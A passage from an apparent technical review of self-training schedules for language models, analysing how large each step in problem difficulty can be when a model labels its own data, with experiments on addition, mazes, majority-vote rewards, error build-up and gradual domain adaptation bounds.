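| 5 | 2% | 0% |

Accuracy can fall quickly beyond the safe range. For the smaller model, going one digit too far would make 9% of direct answers wrong, and going two digits too far would make 67% wrong. A developer with only a rough estimate of the range should stay well inside it.

The range for direct answers also stayed short in the smaller model, even after 16 rounds of self-training, while the range for reasoning steps grew well beyond the training data. So the growth that Lee and colleagues found isn't guaranteed and can differ between two ways of answering the same problem.

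Shin and colleagues extended the range in another way, by building labels for large grids from the model's routes through single rooms. The labels therefore depend heavily on single-room accuracy. After twelve rounds, accuracy on grids of 2 to 13 rooms averaged 80.9% for models that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms, but only 19.4% for models that started at 79.9%. The gap is so large because errors compound across rooms. If a 13-room label joins 13 independent single-room answers, it is entirely correct 92% of the time at 99.4% accuracy per room, but only 5% of the time at 79.9%.

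### Transfer between levels on ordinary questions

Addition and mazes have clear rules that apply at every length. Science and reasoning questions usually don't, so what a model learns at one level may help less at the next.

Kordi and colleagues measured this on the six question sets they had sorted into ten difficulty levels each. They fine-tuned seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on correct answers from one level at a time. They then tested each model on the other nine levels and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

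Training on one difficulty level usually helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than the original. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, Qwen2.5 14B did well on nearby easy levels but quickly got worse in the harder half.

The pattern was weaker on some benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning made almost no difference at any level. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between levels, while the Llama models mostly didn't. Some training sets were also very small (the smallest benchmark had 756 questions, or about 76 per level), so part of the variation could be chance.

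These results favour small steps, but they show only how much training changes accuracy, and the safe range depends on how high accuracy is. A model might gain nothing at the next level because it already answers 95% of the questions correctly, or gain ten points and still get half of them wrong. Kordi and colleagues also trained on only one level at a time, so they didn't test whether a series of small steps would carry a model further than one large step.

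Difficulty measures for ordinary questions are imprecise, so a level that is only slightly harder on average can include some questions far beyond the model's ability. Lee and colleagues describe this imprecision as an obstacle to using their schedules outside artificial tasks.

### Estimating the range without the answers

A developer without answers to the harder problems has to estimate how accurate the model's labels are. The easiest way is to measure how often several models, or several samples from one model, give the same answer.

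Suppose two models are equally accurate, make mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer. They agree only when both are right, so if each has accuracy *p*, they agree on a fraction *p*² of the problems. If they agree on 81% of the problems, then each is 90% accurate.

Real models often make the same mistakes, which makes this estimate too high. If two models are both right on the same 70% of problems and give matching wrong answers on half of the rest, they agree on 85%, and the formula would put their accuracy at 92% rather than 70%. Shared mistakes, such as the dropped digits in Lee and colleagues' experiments, are likely when the models have similar training.

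A better method is to measure how agreement relates to accuracy on levels with known answers, then assume the relationship holds at the next level. If 95% of labels with at least 80% agreement are correct on the known levels, the developer expects about 95% of labels with that much agreement to be correct at the next level. This estimate will be too high if the majority answer is wrong more often on harder problems.

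Agreement helps identify better labels. *MILES* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1-mini labelled problems, its high-agreement labels were more accurate than majority-vote labels for the full set on every benchmark tested. But this comparison doesn't show whether the selected labels are accurate enough, and a strict agreement rule may leave out most of the problems at a harder level.

Yu and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy both rose over three training rounds on their unlabelled mathematics problems, while the problems selected for training got harder. But agreement also rises after training on wrong answers, so a rise in agreement alone can't show that the next step in difficulty is safe.

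A developer could also hold back some of the levels that have correct labels. With labels for 1 to 16 digits, for example, they could train a trial model on 1 to 12 and test it on 13 to 16. This test needs no new labels and shows roughly how far the first step can go. The estimate may be too low if the safe range grows with training, or too high for later rounds, when the training data includes wrong labels. The final model may also extrapolate differently from the trial model. Lee and colleagues found large differences in multiplication even between models trained on identical data with different random seeds.

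The most direct method is to pay experts to label a small set of problems at the next level and compare their answers with the model's. The set still has to be fairly large to show that accuracy is high. If a model gets all of 50 randomly chosen problems right, its true accuracy could still be as low as 94%, at 95% confidence. With 128 problems, the number in Zhang and Parkes' tests, the lower limit is 97.7%. Showing that accuracy is at least 99% takes 299 problems with no mistakes.

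Errors in the expert labels limit what the test can show. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts get 89.8% of questions right on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If 90% of the expert labels are correct, a perfect model will score about 90%. The test then can't distinguish it from a model that makes some mistakes, especially the same mistakes the experts make.

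A random test set can also miss rare, difficult cases. In a sum of two random 20-digit numbers, a carry almost never passes through every digit. Lee and colleagues built sums where it does, and a model trained on ordinary addition got only about 80% of them right. Shin and colleagues found a larger gap on the task of finding the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. Overall accuracy was high, but it was close to zero on strings whose longest run crossed the join between two halves and was at least three symbols longer than any run within either half.

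Testing every level separately, at 299 problems per level, would take about 25,000 expert labels for the 84 steps from 16 to 100 digits. If accuracy falls steadily as problems get harder, one test several levels ahead can cover all the levels in between.

A developer can also train the model on expert labels. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jelassi and colleagues, who found that adding a small number of correctly labelled long examples can let a model generalise to longer multiplication problems. The developer can't test the model on problems it has trained on, so they have to decide how many of the labels to keep for testing.

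## How labels fail when the next problems are too hard

When a schedule goes past the safe range, the model trains on wrong labels, which can make it less accurate. Its labels for the next round then contain more errors, and this repeats until training fails. The model can also learn to give the same answer to every question, because a method that rewards agreement rewards this too. More accurate labels stop errors from building up, but even a model that starts well can drift towards a constant answer if its own latest votes keep determining the reward.

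### When voting stops helping

With enough samples, a majority vote labels a problem correctly if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. The table compares two problems. On the first, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. On the second, the figures are 30% and 35%. The calculation assumes the remaining answers all differ from one another.

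| Answers sampled | Chance of a correct label, 40% right against 30% wrong | Chance of a correct label, 30% right against 35% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 16 | 68% | 40% |
| 64 | 83% | 31% |
| 256 | 97% | 16% |
| 1,024 | over 99% | 2% |

Even when the most common answer is wrong, a vote over a few samples gives a better label than a single sample, because it removes the scattered answers that a single sample often gives. Beyond about ten samples, adding more makes the label worse.

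The success rate alone therefore doesn't show how accurate the voted labels will be. Suppose a model answers each problem at some level correctly in 35% of samples. If the most common wrong answer to each problem appears in 25% of samples, a vote over many samples will label nearly every problem correctly. If it appears in 40%, the vote will label nearly all of them incorrectly. Voting produces more wrong labels at harder levels because a wrong answer is more common than the correct one on more of the problems.

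Training then widens the lead of the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when the reward goes to that answer, its probability converges to 1. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 35% and the right one at 30%, and each pass of training doubles the odds of the wrong answer. After four passes, the model gives the wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 5% of the time. A developer who then got a checker would need about 20 samples to find a correct answer, compared with about three at the start.

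### Errors that build up across rounds

Lee and colleagues call the build-up of errors an "error avalanche". For reverse addition, they compared the accuracy of each round's labels with the trained model's accuracy on sums one digit longer. The model's accuracy was usually lower, so label quality tended to fall from round to round.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly errors carry over. Let *e*_r be the share of wrong labels in round *r*. Suppose the harder problems add a share *a* of new errors each round, and every wrong label leads to *b* wrong labels in the next round:

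*e*_(r+1) = *a* + *b* · *e*_r

If *a* is 0.5% and *b* is 0.5, the error rate levels off at 1%. If *b* is 1.2 instead, the error rate reaches 13% in the tenth round and 36% in the fifteenth. A larger increment raises *a* because the model makes more mistakes on harder problems. A filter removes some of the errors before they carry over.

Lee and colleagues ran several tasks with and without a filter while keeping the same schedule of difficulty:

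| Task | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | accuracy declines within 10 rounds | over 98% up to 70 digits (answer length) |
| 6-by-6 multiplication after 7 rounds | 13.7% | near-perfect (answer length and vote) |
| Mazes with longer paths | labels get worse until training collapses | paths of up to 30 moves (vote) |
| Mazes with more nodes | gradual decline | labels stay over 99.7% correct (vote) |

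These runs show that a schedule can fail with one filter and work with another. Because only the filter changed, they don't show what a larger or smaller step would have done.

In multiplication, voting worked better than the length filter, and the two together worked best. Requiring at least four of five models to agree raised label accuracy from 31% to 93.3% on 5-by-6 products, but it can discard most problems. If the five models were each 31% accurate and made independent mistakes, at least four would be right on only about 3.5% of problems.

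The problems that survive the vote are probably easier than the ones it discards. A strict filter therefore removes wrong labels but also makes the step in difficulty smaller than scheduled. To separate these effects, researchers could train one model on the surviving problems and another on a random sample of the same size from the whole level, with correct labels for both.

For the mazes, Lee and colleagues also tried an external checker. Checking that every move was legal helped much more than checking that the path ended in the right place. The vote, which required three models to agree, did about as well as the checker, so the models probably rarely made the same mistake on a maze. On a task where models share mistakes, the checker should have a clear advantage.

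### How many errors a model can absorb

Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of errors directly, by adding wrong labels to the reverse-addition data at the end of round 5 or round 20. They then continued for five more rounds. To make the errors realistic, they first looked at the model's own mistakes. Wrong digits were usually off by one, and missing digits were mostly near the end of the answer. They used four kinds of error:

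- a random number of the right length in place of the answer
- changes of one up or down in the last three digits
- one to three digits removed from the last three positions
- changed digits and removed digits together

The model tolerated errors up to a certain level, beyond which its accuracy on the next length fell sharply. In the formula, *b* seems to be below 1 while errors are rare and above 1 once they are common. A schedule that adds a few errors per round can therefore stay below the threshold indefinitely, while one large jump in difficulty can cross it in a single round.

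The realistic errors did more harm than the random ones. A random answer has no pattern to learn, but a model can learn to drop a digit and then drop digits on longer sums too. So an experiment that uses only random errors will probably overestimate how many of its own mistakes a model can tolerate in training.

The model tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5. It may have learned the procedure better by then, or the bad batch may have mattered less because it was a smaller share of the data. Either way, a number of wrong labels that ruins training early on can be harmless later. The step in difficulty was the same in all these runs, so they measure tolerance for errors but not how many errors a given step produces.

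Later rounds didn't correct old mistakes. Lee and colleagues collected the 19-digit sums the model had labelled wrongly and retested it on them after further training. Its accuracy on these sums fell with each round, so it was memorising its errors. Relabelling the old problems with a later model would therefore tend to reproduce the same wrong answers. But the model could still go on to longer sums, apparently treating the memorised mistakes as exceptions.

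### Agreement on the same answer to every question

In reinforcement learning, a majority vote over sampled answers can supply a reward instead of a label to copy. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This is often called self-rewarded training.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, rewarding answers that agreed with one another initially worked about as well as training on correct answers. On DAPO, a set of difficult mathematics problems, performance peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model ended up responding to every question with a string of random tokens followed by the same answer, such as 1, which earned a high reward because the answers agreed.

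Switching to a constant answer raises the reward more on hard questions, where fewer samples agree. The average reward on a question equals the share of samples that match the majority answer, so the switch adds only 0.1 if 90% already match but 0.65 if 35% do. This fits the finding that the same method collapsed earlier on DAPO than on MATH-12K, an easier set.

Training on only the easiest third of DAPO stayed stable for three passes through the data, and final performance was close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers on the whole set. The easy problems could be selected without correct answers, because choosing them by how often the model's answers agreed with each other worked as well as choosing them by success rate.

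This is good evidence that easier data helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the easy set was also a third of the size and the model saw each question more often. Three passes over a third of the questions is the same amount of training as one pass over all of them. Training on a small set can also be stable for reasons other than difficulty. When the researchers trained the model on just 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its accuracy stayed high because it settled on one answer for nearly every problem and then had almost nothing left to gain. Training on a random third of DAPO would show how much of the stability comes from the smaller size.

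Another experiment separates the effect of wrong labels from the effect of drift towards a constant answer. The researchers had the original model vote once on every question and used the stored results as labels throughout training. Many stored labels on a hard set are presumably wrong, but training was much more stable than with fresh votes and reached about the same performance. A constant answer earns a reward only on the few questions whose stored label matches it, whereas labels from fresh votes change as the model changes, so the constant answer can eventually earn a reward on every question.

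The developer can also stop training before the collapse. Holding back 1% of DAPO, with its correct answers, was enough to find a good stopping point, because performance peaked at about the same time on all the test sets. Even without correct answers, a developer can count how often the same answer appears across unrelated questions. A sharp rise would reveal this kind of collapse, but this check wouldn't detect a model that gives a different wrong answer to each question.

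*Co-rewarding* (2025) found similar failures on both MATH and a version of DAPO, where training collapsed under majority voting and two other methods in which a model rewards itself. The model trained by majority vote sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer, because its other samples gave that answer. Its responses also became short, while training on correct answers made responses longer. MATH is the easier set, so moderate difficulty doesn't guarantee stable training.

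Whether labels remain useful also depends on how well the model already knows the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that, among the combinations of model and subject it tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics stayed stable under long training with majority votes. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B failed on science questions, where its reward rose sharply just before its performance fell. When the reward was based on the model's confidence instead, even the mathematics model collapsed after about 200 steps. None of these comparisons tested a gradual increase in difficulty.

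Training on majority votes doesn't always lead to collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that such training can closely follow training on checked answers even when some votes are wrong, and tries to explain when votes can replace checking. It also acknowledges the reported collapses and the risk of losing the right answer when the consensus is wrong.

### Raising difficulty gradually and skipping unclear votes

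In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a gradual schedule could prevent collapse in small models. Their method, CuMa, divides mathematics problems into five levels and trains on them in order, using the majority vote as the reward. It skips any question where no two of the eight sampled answers agree. A language model also writes extra unlabelled problems for each level.

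They compared it with plain majority voting on Math 500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Plain voting | CuMa | Training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% |

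CuMa made a large difference only for the smallest model. Early in training, often none of that model's samples were correct, so voting could only produce a wrong answer. For the larger models, CuMa gained at most 0.6 points over plain voting.

The starting score didn't predict which model would collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 3.8% on Math 500, far below the smallest model's score, but plain voting raised it to 53.6%. The model had scored 55% on grade-school word problems before training, so its low starting score on Math 500 probably came from giving answers in the wrong format. A developer who uses the success rate to choose a step should first check that the model's answers are in a readable format.

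Roy and colleagues also trained the smallest model with plain voting on different ranges of difficulty. Its Math 500 score was best when it trained on levels 1 and 2, and it nearly collapsed when the range extended to level 4. Each run used its whole range from the start, so the experiment didn't compare a gradual rise in difficulty with a sudden one.

The test of CuMa's separate parts comes closer, but its results are hard to interpret:

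| Version of CuMa | Math 500 score of the smallest model |
|---|---|
| Full method | 32.8% |
| Without skipping unclear votes | 30.7% |
| Without the extra problems | 24.5% |
| Without the easy-to-hard order | 20.1% |

If Roy and colleagues restored each part before removing the next, the difficulty order adds 12.7 points. If they removed the parts cumulatively, as their description suggests, it adds only 4.4 points, but then the last version is plain voting, which scored 0.0% in the main comparison. The order seems to help, but how much is uncertain. Every version with this order moved up one level at a time, so the test only compares having a schedule with having none.

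Skipping questions with unclear votes doesn't remove confident mistakes. A wrong answer that the model gives 35% of the time appears at least twice in eight samples 83% of the time, which is enough for the question to stay in training. The rule mainly removes questions on which the model is guessing, where any reward would be close to random.

### Keeping less common answers

If the right answer has 30% of the samples and a wrong one has 35%, a majority vote gives the right answer no reward at all. *RESTRAIN* (2025) describes a method that avoids committing to one answer. For each question, it works as follows:

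1. The model samples several answers, and the program counts how often each one appears.
2. If the most common answer appears too few times, every answer gets a penalty. The model learns to move away from all of them.
3. Otherwise, the program treats each distinct answer in turn as if it were correct and calculates the training update that would follow.
4. It adds these updates together, giving more weight to the answers with more votes.

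Suppose the weights equal the vote shares. In the 30-against-35 case, the right answer and the leading wrong one both become more likely, and the scattered answers become less likely. The wrong answer gains somewhat faster, so the method doesn't solve the problem. But the right answer stays available longer, and training on other questions may help it overtake the wrong one.

Step 2 penalises every answer to an uncertain question, whereas CuMa learns nothing from such questions. The penalty could be useful if the model is nearly always wrong on these questions, but it also punishes any correct answer in the sample, so the threshold for a clear vote matters more than it does in CuMa.

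According to *RESTRAIN*, the method nearly matched training on correct answers. It raised the share of single answers that were correct by up to 140.7% on AIME 2025 and up to 19.6% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. These increases are relative, so a rise from 5% to 12% is a 140% increase. The results support using more of the vote than just the winning answer, but they concern the reward and don't show how quickly difficulty can rise.

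### An experiment that would isolate the step

Only a few results compare different steps. The failed jump from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 multiplication made both numbers longer at once. Shin and colleagues' addition models failed early whether the step was one digit or two, so we can infer little about the largest step that would have worked.

Ordinary addition would suit a direct test. The researchers could train ten models on correct sums of up to 10 digits, make four copies of each and take every copy to 30 digits with a different step:

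| Digits added per round | Rounds | New sums per round | Training steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 100,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 250,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 500,000 | 30,000 |

Every schedule uses 1 million new sums and 60,000 training steps. Each round should draw evenly from all the new lengths, so a schedule with large increments doesn't skip any. The filter should be the same throughout, or absent.

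The researchers should then repeat all four schedules with correct labels. If the model reaches 30 digits in two rounds with correct labels but fails with its own labels, wrong labels are the cause. If it fails with both, the schedule is the cause, perhaps because the model trains on too many lengths at once. Measuring label accuracy at every length would show whether failure from a large step is gradual or begins at a threshold, as in the experiments with added errors.

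A similar test is possible with reasoning problems. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* compares a model's own supervision with correct labels on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver has to work out who does which. These puzzles have definite solutions and adjustable difficulty. To test the size of the difficulty increment, researchers could start with puzzles about three characters and add one, two or four characters per round. With majority votes as the reward, they would need to record how often the right answer leads the vote before each round, as well as the model's accuracy afterwards. If large steps fail, accuracy alone wouldn't show whether wrong answers already led on the new puzzles or training turned correct majorities into wrong ones.

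## Why steps can be too small as well as too large

Large increments put wrong labels into the training data, but very small increments can also add errors. Smaller increments require more rounds to reach the same target, and each round can introduce errors of its own. With a fixed budget, more rounds also leave fewer problems for each round.

The best number of rounds therefore lies between one big jump and a very long series of tiny steps. Researchers studying gradually shifting data look for this number when a model trains on its own labels, while Liu and colleagues do so when an external checker filters the answers.

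### Self-training on gradually shifting data

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies models whose inputs change a little at a time. One of its tasks is to classify gender from portraits of high school seniors. A model trained on labelled photos from 1905 to 1935 got 98% right on other photos from those years, but only 75% on photos from 1969 to 1973.

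Their method, gradual self-training, works through the years in between. The model labels the next group of photos, trains on those labels and moves on to the group after that. This is a series of supervision rounds with time in place of difficulty, except that each round trains only on the newest group. Kumar and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on the portraits and on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees:

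| Method | Accuracy on the most rotated digits | Accuracy on the latest portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final group only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all groups pooled together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Pooling all the groups, which is close to using a fixed mixture, did far worse on the rotated digits than taking them in order. The order can therefore matter a great deal when a model labels its own data.

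A small example from the same work shows why one jump can fail where two steps succeed. All the positive examples start at (1, 1), and the first classifier uses only the second coordinate. The positive examples then move to (1, 1/3) and later to (1, −1/3). The negative examples are always at the mirror image. If the classifier skips the middle position, it labels every example at the last one wrongly, and training on those labels doesn't help. If it trains at the middle position first, it has to rely mainly on the first coordinate to keep its boundary far enough from the examples. The first coordinate never changes sign, so the classifier still labels every example correctly at the last position.

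### A bound that multiplies the error each round

Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much damage each round can do. Their classifiers try to keep every example at least a certain distance, the margin, from the boundary between the two classes. If no example moves by more than a fraction *u* of the margin in one round, the loss grows by a factor of at most 2/(1 − *u*). (The loss counts errors and also correct answers that are too close to the boundary. The full bound has extra terms for limited data and for classes that no classifier can fully separate.) After *T* rounds, this gives

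error ≤ exp(*cT*) × initial error, where *c* = ln(2/(1 − *u*))

The 1 − *u* reflects the size of the step, because a larger shift moves more examples across the boundary before the model labels them. The 2 is there because wrong labels can both pull the new classifier away from the best one and make its training score look better than its true accuracy.

Suppose the examples have to move by three margins in total, in equal steps:

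| Rounds | Step, as a share of the margin | Largest growth in one round | Largest growth overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | no limit | no limit |
| 4 | 75% | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 5 | 60% | 5 times | 3,125 times |
| 6 | 50% | 4 times | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 30% | 2.9 times | about 36,000 times |
| 30 | 10% | 2.2 times | about 25 billion times |

Five rounds are best here. With three, the bound fails completely, and with 30, the doubling in each round outweighs the benefit of the smaller steps. But even with five rounds, the initial loss must be below about 0.03% for the bound to guarantee anything.

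Kumar and colleagues constructed a case where the error does grow exponentially. All the examples lie on a line, and the classifier calls everything to the right of zero positive. At first, 1% of the examples are positives just to the left of zero, so the classifier gets them wrong. Over two rounds, another 0.5% of the examples move from the right side to the same spot. After the first round they are halfway there, where the classifier still labels them correctly, so training on its own labels doesn't move the boundary. In the second round they cross zero, and the error rises to 1.5%. Each later pair of rounds moves twice as many examples as the pair before. The error reaches 2.5% after four rounds, 8.5% after eight and 32.5% after twelve, although a boundary further to the left would have made no errors in any round.

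The bound is therefore tight, meaning that it can't be improved under the same assumptions. But the example requires the number of data points crossing the boundary to double every two rounds, and there is no reason to expect that of ordinary data. Lee and colleagues' reverse-addition models stayed near-perfect over 84 rounds, which would be almost impossible if errors kept doubling.

Extra rounds can do harm even when the data doesn't change. For that case, Kumar and colleagues proved that the loss after *T* rounds is at most *T* + 1 times the initial loss, and gave an example in which self-training doubles the loss. Under stronger assumptions, errors don't have to build up. Their version of gradual self-training finds the best classifier for the final group if each class forms a round Gaussian cluster, the shifts are small, the starting classifier is close to the best one, and unlabelled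 data is unlimited.

### A bound that adds the error instead

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much milder bound for the same method:

final error ≤ ε₀ + O(*T*Δ + *T*/√*n*) + Õ(1/√(*nT*))

*T* is again the number of rounds, and *n* is the number of unlabelled examples in each. O means "up to a constant factor", and Õ also ignores logarithms. The terms are:

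- **ε₀** is the error on the original labelled data.
- ***T*Δ** is the total distance the data moves. Δ is the average distance between neighbouring groups, which is roughly how far the examples in one group have to move to match the next.
- ***T*/√*n*** is the error from learning each round's labels from a limited sample. Every round adds some.
- **1/√(*nT*)** reflects the total amount of data, so it shrinks as rounds are added.

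Wang and colleagues' error bound grows linearly with the number of rounds, whereas the 2020 bound grows exponentially. This is mainly because they bound the error each round adds, while the older proof multiplies the previous error by a constant.

To find the best number of rounds, suppose the total distance is fixed and the groups are evenly spaced along the shortest path. *T*Δ is then the same for every schedule, and only two terms depend on *T*:

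*A* · *T*/√*n* + *B*/√(*nT*)

*A* and *B* are the constants hidden by the O notation. The sum is smallest at *T* = (*B*/2*A*)^(2/3). If the constants are equal, *T* is 0.63, so one round is best. Ten rounds would be best if *B* were about 63 times *A*. Nobody has measured these constants for language models, so the formula can't give an actual number of rounds.

Wang and colleagues handle this by putting a limit, Δ_max, on the average distance per round. Under the formula, the best choice is then the fewest rounds the limit allows. For digits that rotate by 60 degrees in total, a limit of 5 degrees gives 12 rounds. But the planner still has to find the limit some other way, such as measuring the safe range. The bound gives no reason to avoid a large jump, because *T*Δ is the same for one jump of 60 degrees as for 12 steps of 5. It therefore can't explain why gradual self-training reached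 87.9% on rotated digits when the direct jump reached 33.0%.

The case for few rounds is stronger when the total amount of data is fixed. If *N* examples are split evenly over *T* rounds, each round has *n* = *N*/*T* examples. The last term becomes 1/√*N*, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds, while *T*/√*n* becomes *T*^1.5/√*N*. Going from 10 rounds to 20 then makes the error from the *T*/√*n* term 2.8 times as large.

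Wang and colleagues tested different numbers of rounds on four datasets, including the portraits and the rotated digits. As the number increased, the error on the final group first fell and then rose. Each added round brought another *n* examples, so part of the initial fall could come from having more data. The later rise is more convincing because it happened despite the extra data.

The route also matters. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the total distance is smallest when the intermediate groups lie on the shortest path from the first to the last. For example, rotating digits to 80 degrees and then back to 60 covers 100 degrees instead of 60. In a difficulty schedule, the equivalent would be a detour through problem types that the target doesn't need. When too few groups are available, the paper's method creates new ones by interpolating between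 the existing ones. This improved accuracy, but there was again a best number of groups to add.

### Whether harder problems resemble shifted inputs

Applying these bounds to difficulty assumes that making a problem harder is like rotating an image of a digit. The comparison works best for tasks such as addition, where the correct procedure is the same at every length. This matches He, Wang and colleagues' assumption that the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed. A model that has just learned 16-digit sums also usually gets most 17-digit sums right.

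A rotated digit isn't inherently harder to read than an upright one. A model trained on rotated digits can read them just as well, whereas a longer sum always has more steps where a model can make a mistake. Kumar and colleagues assume that some classifier of the kind they train does well on every group. That assumption may fail for hard mathematics problems, where the model could be too small to do well however the rounds are arranged. The lowest error it can achieve would then rise as the problems get harder.

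Both theories also cover only tasks with two possible labels, so two wrong labels for the same example always agree. A language model can give many different wrong answers to a mathematics problem, which makes mistakes easier to catch by voting. Neither bound accounts for this, so both may be too pessimistic for a schedule with a good filter.

Distance is the hardest part to carry over to mathematics problems, because there is no accepted way to measure how far one set is from another. A fall in success rate from 80% to 60% doesn't measure this distance, since the same fall could occur whether the new problems are slightly longer versions of the old ones or come from an unfamiliar topic.

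An experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows that the share of data replaced each round can be a misleading measure of step size. They kept the same first and last groups of digits but changed the 20 rounds between them. In each round, they replaced another 5% of the nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, instead of rotating every digit a little further. The mixture changed slowly, but every new digit was rotated much further than the old ones. The final accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as the 33.0% from jumping directly to the last group.

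Slowly raising the share of very hard problems increases the average difficulty gradually, but a model that labels its own problems still has to label some far outside its safe range from the start. For such a model, this approach is therefore not the same as taking small steps.

### Many small updates need soft labels

Dividing training into more rounds also changes how much the model should learn in each one. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2026) analysed this for a simple classifier that separates two clusters of points. The classifier starts with some correct labels, then trains on a new batch of its own labels in every round.

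With few rounds, it is best to change the model a lot each time and train only on labels it is confident about. With many rounds, it is better to make small changes and use soft labels. A soft label keeps the model's uncertainty, such as a 70% chance of the first class, while a hard label turns this into a definite answer. Many hard labels near the decision boundary would push the model too far in one round. Soft labels let it learn a little from each batch while adding very little noise.

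When the two clusters were the same size, many rounds of this kind did almost as well as training on the same amount of correctly labelled data. But performance became extremely poor when each round's batch fell below a certain size relative to the number of input features. A developer who splits a fixed dataset into more and more rounds would eventually reach that point. Takahashi's comparisons don't include this effect, because the batch size stays the same, so more rounds mean more data in total.

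The result comes from a statistical physics method that isn't fully rigorous, though it agreed well with simulations. A bigger limitation is that the data doesn't shift in the numerical analysis, so the "small steps" are small changes to the model rather than small increases in difficulty.

When the data does shift, soft labels can reduce accuracy. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on rotated digits, they reduced it from 83.8% to 44.1%. A model can match its own soft labels perfectly without changing, which is a problem if it has to adapt to new data. These results give reasons both for and against using soft labels in a difficulty schedule with many rounds, so they would need to be tested on problems that get steadily harder.

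### When a checker filters the answers

Liu and colleagues analyse rounds in which the model answers *n* questions and trains only on the answers a checker accepts. A better model gets more answers accepted, so it has more training data in the next round and can improve further. The effect weakens as the success rate rises. Going from 10% to 20% doubles the number of accepted answers, but 80% to 90% adds only an eighth. The guaranteed success rate therefore levels off below 100%.

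When each round moves to a harder level, the guarantee is

*H*(*x*) = 1 − γ − *k*/√(*ax* − *s*)

- ***x*** is the model's success rate on the current level.
- ***a*** is its success rate on the next level divided by its rate on the current one. A fall from 60% to 50% gives *a* = 0.83.
- ***k*** is the cost of limited data. It shrinks with the square root of *n*, so four times as many questions halve it.
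- ***s*** allows for an unlucky sample and also shrinks as *n* grows.
- **γ** is the share of questions on which the model may do much worse than its average.

The product *ax* is the model's success rate on the new level before training there, so it is also the share of answers that the checker accepts. *H*(*x*) is the guaranteed success rate there after training.

Suppose γ and *s* are zero, *k* is 0.1 and the current success rate is 0.9:

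| *a* | Share of answers accepted | Guaranteed success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | none |

A step that halves the success rate lowers the guarantee very little here. The guarantee falls steeply only when the checker accepts so few answers that the model has almost nothing to learn from.

The same formula shows the downside of too many rounds. Suppose the model's success rate on the target level is a hundredth of its rate on the current one, and spending the whole budget in a single round would give *k* = 0.1. With *R* equal rounds, *a* becomes 0.01^(1/*R*), and *k* becomes 0.1 × √*R* because each round has fewer questions.

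| Rounds | *a* in each round | *k* in each round | Guaranteed success rate on the target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | none |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 51% |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 42% |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.40 | none |

About four rounds are best. If the target were closer, with an overall ratio of 0.5, a single round would guarantee 85% and four rounds only 75%. The best number of rounds therefore depends on both the distance and the budget. These values of *k* are only illustrative and make training look far more effective than it was in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen3-8B gained about three points on grade-school problems in three rounds.

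Liu and colleagues use guarantees like these to compare a staged schedule, which moves from easy to hard rounds, with a fixed mixture. They prove that the staged schedule has the higher guarantee under certain conditions. The advantage requires the least data when the ratio between neighbouring levels is moderate, and more data when the ratio is uncertain. Near a critical budget, the staged schedule has a proven advantage over a much narrower range of starting success rates.

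A higher guarantee doesn't prove that a schedule performs better. If one schedule is guaranteed at least 51% and another at least 42%, the first could still reach 60% and the second 70%. The theorem makes it plausible that moderate steps are best, but only experiments can show whether they are.

### Tests on shortest paths and single levels

Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The model had to give the length of the shortest path between two points in a network, or −1 if there was no path. They varied how far apart the difficulty levels were and compared easy-to-hard rounds with the fixed mixture.

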